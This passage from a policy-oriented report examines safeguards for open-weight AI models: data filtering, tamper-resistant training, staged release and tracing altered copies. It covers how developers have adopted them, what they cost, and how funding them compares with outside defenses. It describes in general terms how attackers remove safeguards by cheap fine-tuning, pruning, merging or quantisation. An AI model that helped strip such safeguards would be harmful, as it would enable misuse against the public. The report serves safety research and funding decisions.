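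Thinking Machines, a US open-weight developer that published the models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, may be a smaller source of money. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* calls safe open-weight models public goods and says the company will soon offer grants for safety research.

### What still needs research

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in five areas. They also checked what the developers of ten widely downloaded models released in 2025 had written about safeguards in each area.

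| Area | Open problems | One unanswered question | Developers that mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training data | 3 | Can filtering remove offensive hacking skills but leave defensive ones? | 6 |
| Training that resists tampering | 3 | Can safeguards still work when a model looks up dangerous information? | 0 |
| Tests that tamper with the model | 4 | Which attacks must a test include to find the worst case? | 1 |
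| Releasing a model in stages | 3 | Can a developer keep some layers private without attackers reconstructing them? | 0 |
| Tracing altered copies | 3 | How can a hosting site tell which model a copy came from? | 0 |

They say where work is missing but don't rank the 16 problems. As far as they know, nobody has addressed the second question in the table, which is about a safeguard that stops a model from using dangerous information it finds and that an attacker can't easily remove. They also know of no direct test of whether a large model that is ignorant of a field uses search results less well than one that knows the field. They think this is likely, since human experts search better in their own fields than beginners do.

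Most research on attacks concerns fine-tuning, although people can also weaken safeguards by deleting parts of a model, merging it with another or storing its weights less precisely. Casper and colleagues say researchers haven't yet properly tried these other methods against models trained to resist tampering.

### Have open-weight developers adopted any of it?

Developers reported little use of the five kinds of safeguard in 2025. The documents for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of them, and Alibaba gave data filtering at most three sentences. Six developers mentioned filtering, but some were describing data for later training stages, where filtering gives less protection. O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer explained how it filtered, how much it removed or what effect this had. Developers may use safeguards they don't document, so these figures may understate adoption.

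The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more positive. It says major developers are now adopting techniques to make models resist tampering, and cites gpt-oss as an example. But Casper and colleagues found no mention of tamper-resistant training in OpenAI's documents for that model. OpenAI had filtered some data and tested what an attacker could achieve, neither of which makes refusals harder to remove.

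The best evidence of Chinese adoption appeared in October 2026, when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed hacking-related material from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures. It still scored higher than its predecessor, so filtering slowed the growth of its hacking ability but didn't reverse it.

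O'Brien thinks the Moonshot results look weak, and that one could plausibly accuse the company of "safetywashing", or making a product seem safer than it is. A commenter on O'Brien's post doubted that the published weights would be as capable as the model Moonshot had demonstrated. The scores also don't show how quickly somebody could teach the missing skills back, so they don't measure resistance to removal.

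Z.AI has changed its practice too. In August 2026 it let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. It also helped the safety organization Concordia AI write a guide for other developers, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which calls filtering one of the most durable defenses. A year earlier, Z.AI hadn't mentioned filtering in its own documents.

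A method can spread from a mostly closed company to an open-weight one, as it did from OpenAI to Thinking Machines. Before publishing Inkling, Thinking Machines used a framework it credited to OpenAI to train versions that complied with harmful requests and test how dangerous they were. It concluded that these versions added no material risk beyond existing open models. However, it treats filtering as a research question, and its account of the release doesn't mention training the models to resist tampering.

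Open-weight developers have therefore started using filtering, staged release and tests with the safeguards removed. None of these examples involves a method like TAR. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges open-weight developers to build such safeguards into their models, but describes the methods as early-stage and technically demanding.

### What adoption costs a developer

Filtering training data takes little computing power, so the risk of filtering it badly may be the larger burden. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again. Filters also have to work in many languages, and they can remove a lot of harmless text.

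Other methods may be easier to add. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an introduction for people who work on policy, notes that Tice, Radmard and colleagues got most of the benefit of documents about well-behaved AIs by adding them only in the last 10% of training. So a developer could improve a partly trained model without starting over, though nobody has shown that this works in a frontier model or makes safety training hard to remove.

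Training like TAR lowers a model's general ability, and filtering can remove knowledge that customers want. Moonshot says open models help organizations find flaws in their own software, and Hugging Face relied on one to investigate the July break-in. A model that knew much less about hacking might have been less useful for both.

Regulation could change these incentives. A week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. The proposal was still a draft, but if the final rules covered published weights, Chinese developers would have a strong reason to filter. DeepSeek requires separate approval for open-weight releases, which creates a milder incentive within that company.

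### Can research help if one release is unprotected?

Only one team needs to discover a good method, but attackers can still choose any capable open model that lacks it, or a copy of a protected model whose safeguards someone else has removed.

O'Brien now stresses another weakness, that people can give a filtered model the information it lacks. The 2025 study had suggested that this weakness mattered less when people could find the information themselves. In autumn 2026 O'Brien called that view a mistake that came from thinking of models as chatbots. O'Brien already knows how to program but still gets a lot of help from Claude agents that run experiments around the clock. By the same logic, an agent could help an attacker who already has the relevant papers.

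O'Brien concludes that the difficulty is scientific and that applying filtering more widely won't solve it. O'Brien thinks open-weight developers are "only now barely investing" in the simplest approach and should invest much more in finding a robust one.

*Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks*, a short position paper, responds to the general objection that safeguards are futile. It accepts that attackers can remove them, but argues that making removal harder still reduces risk. *The Open-Weight Problem* similarly argues that because removal is now trivial, any real difficulty would be an improvement. One commenter on the position paper was unconvinced, and found it strange to imagine AI agents that keep obeying their developer while their owners are free to alter them in any way.

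Making models harder to tamper with would stop some people with little skill or money, but the added difficulty has to be substantial. Casper and colleagues warn that an attack with thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Altered models also have to stay hard to get after someone first makes one, which depends on how easily copies spread. Sites that host models could remove these copies if they could recognize them, but tracing the origins of every model on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. Research on tracing copies would therefore make resistance to tampering more valuable.

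The objection about unprotected releases is weaker when the concern is accidents. If DeepSeek published a model whose good behavior survived ordinary fine-tuning, the businesses that customize it would be safer even if no other developer did the same.

Research can also do harm if people overestimate its results. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) advises funders to ask about this risk before they support a project, and data filtering is an example of it. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) says that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason to publish a model's weights. In the institute's tests on models that work with proteins, filtering removed the intended abilities and left others mostly intact, but the protection didn't necessarily survive fine-tuning. O'Brien worries that the 2025 study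 made filtering look too good. A developer that trusted filtering too much might publish a model it would otherwise have withheld.

### Would the money do more outside AI?

A funder worried about open models could pay for DNA screening or software repairs instead. These defenses work against an attacker who uses any model, or none, and they don't require AI developers to cooperate. Tse and colleagues include them when judging whether a model is safe enough to publish. A model that is too dangerous for a society without good defenses could be acceptable in one that has them.

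However, DNA screening also has a weakest link, because an attacker can look for a seller that doesn't screen. Software repairs avoid this problem because each repaired system is safer whether or not the others are repaired.

AI should also make repairs easier. Another commenter on O'Brien's posts argues that it is easier for models to spot and fix a flaw than to build a working attack from it, which favors anyone who tries to defend a system. But most successful attacks are on systems that nobody is seriously trying to secure, and better models don't help the owners of those systems unless somebody uses them to make repairs.

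A simple model shows how the two kinds of spending compare. If the number of unrepaired systems halves every $h$ months, the share still exposed after $T$ months is

$$2^{-T/h}$$

Suppose an open model acquires a dangerous hacking ability six months after a closed one, and the share of systems exposed to it halves every two months. Then 12.5% of systems are still exposed when attackers get the open model. Safeguards that hold for two more months would reduce this to 6.25%. Shortening the halving time to a month and a half would alone have the same effect, and doing both would leave about 2.5% exposed.

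With these invented numbers, a funder should compare the cost of a two-month delay with the cost of making repairs a quarter faster. For hacking, the repairs currently look like the safer investment, because people already know how to make them, while no published defense reliably holds off fine-tuning for two months. The comparison is closer in biology, where filtering works best and outside defenses take longer to put in place.
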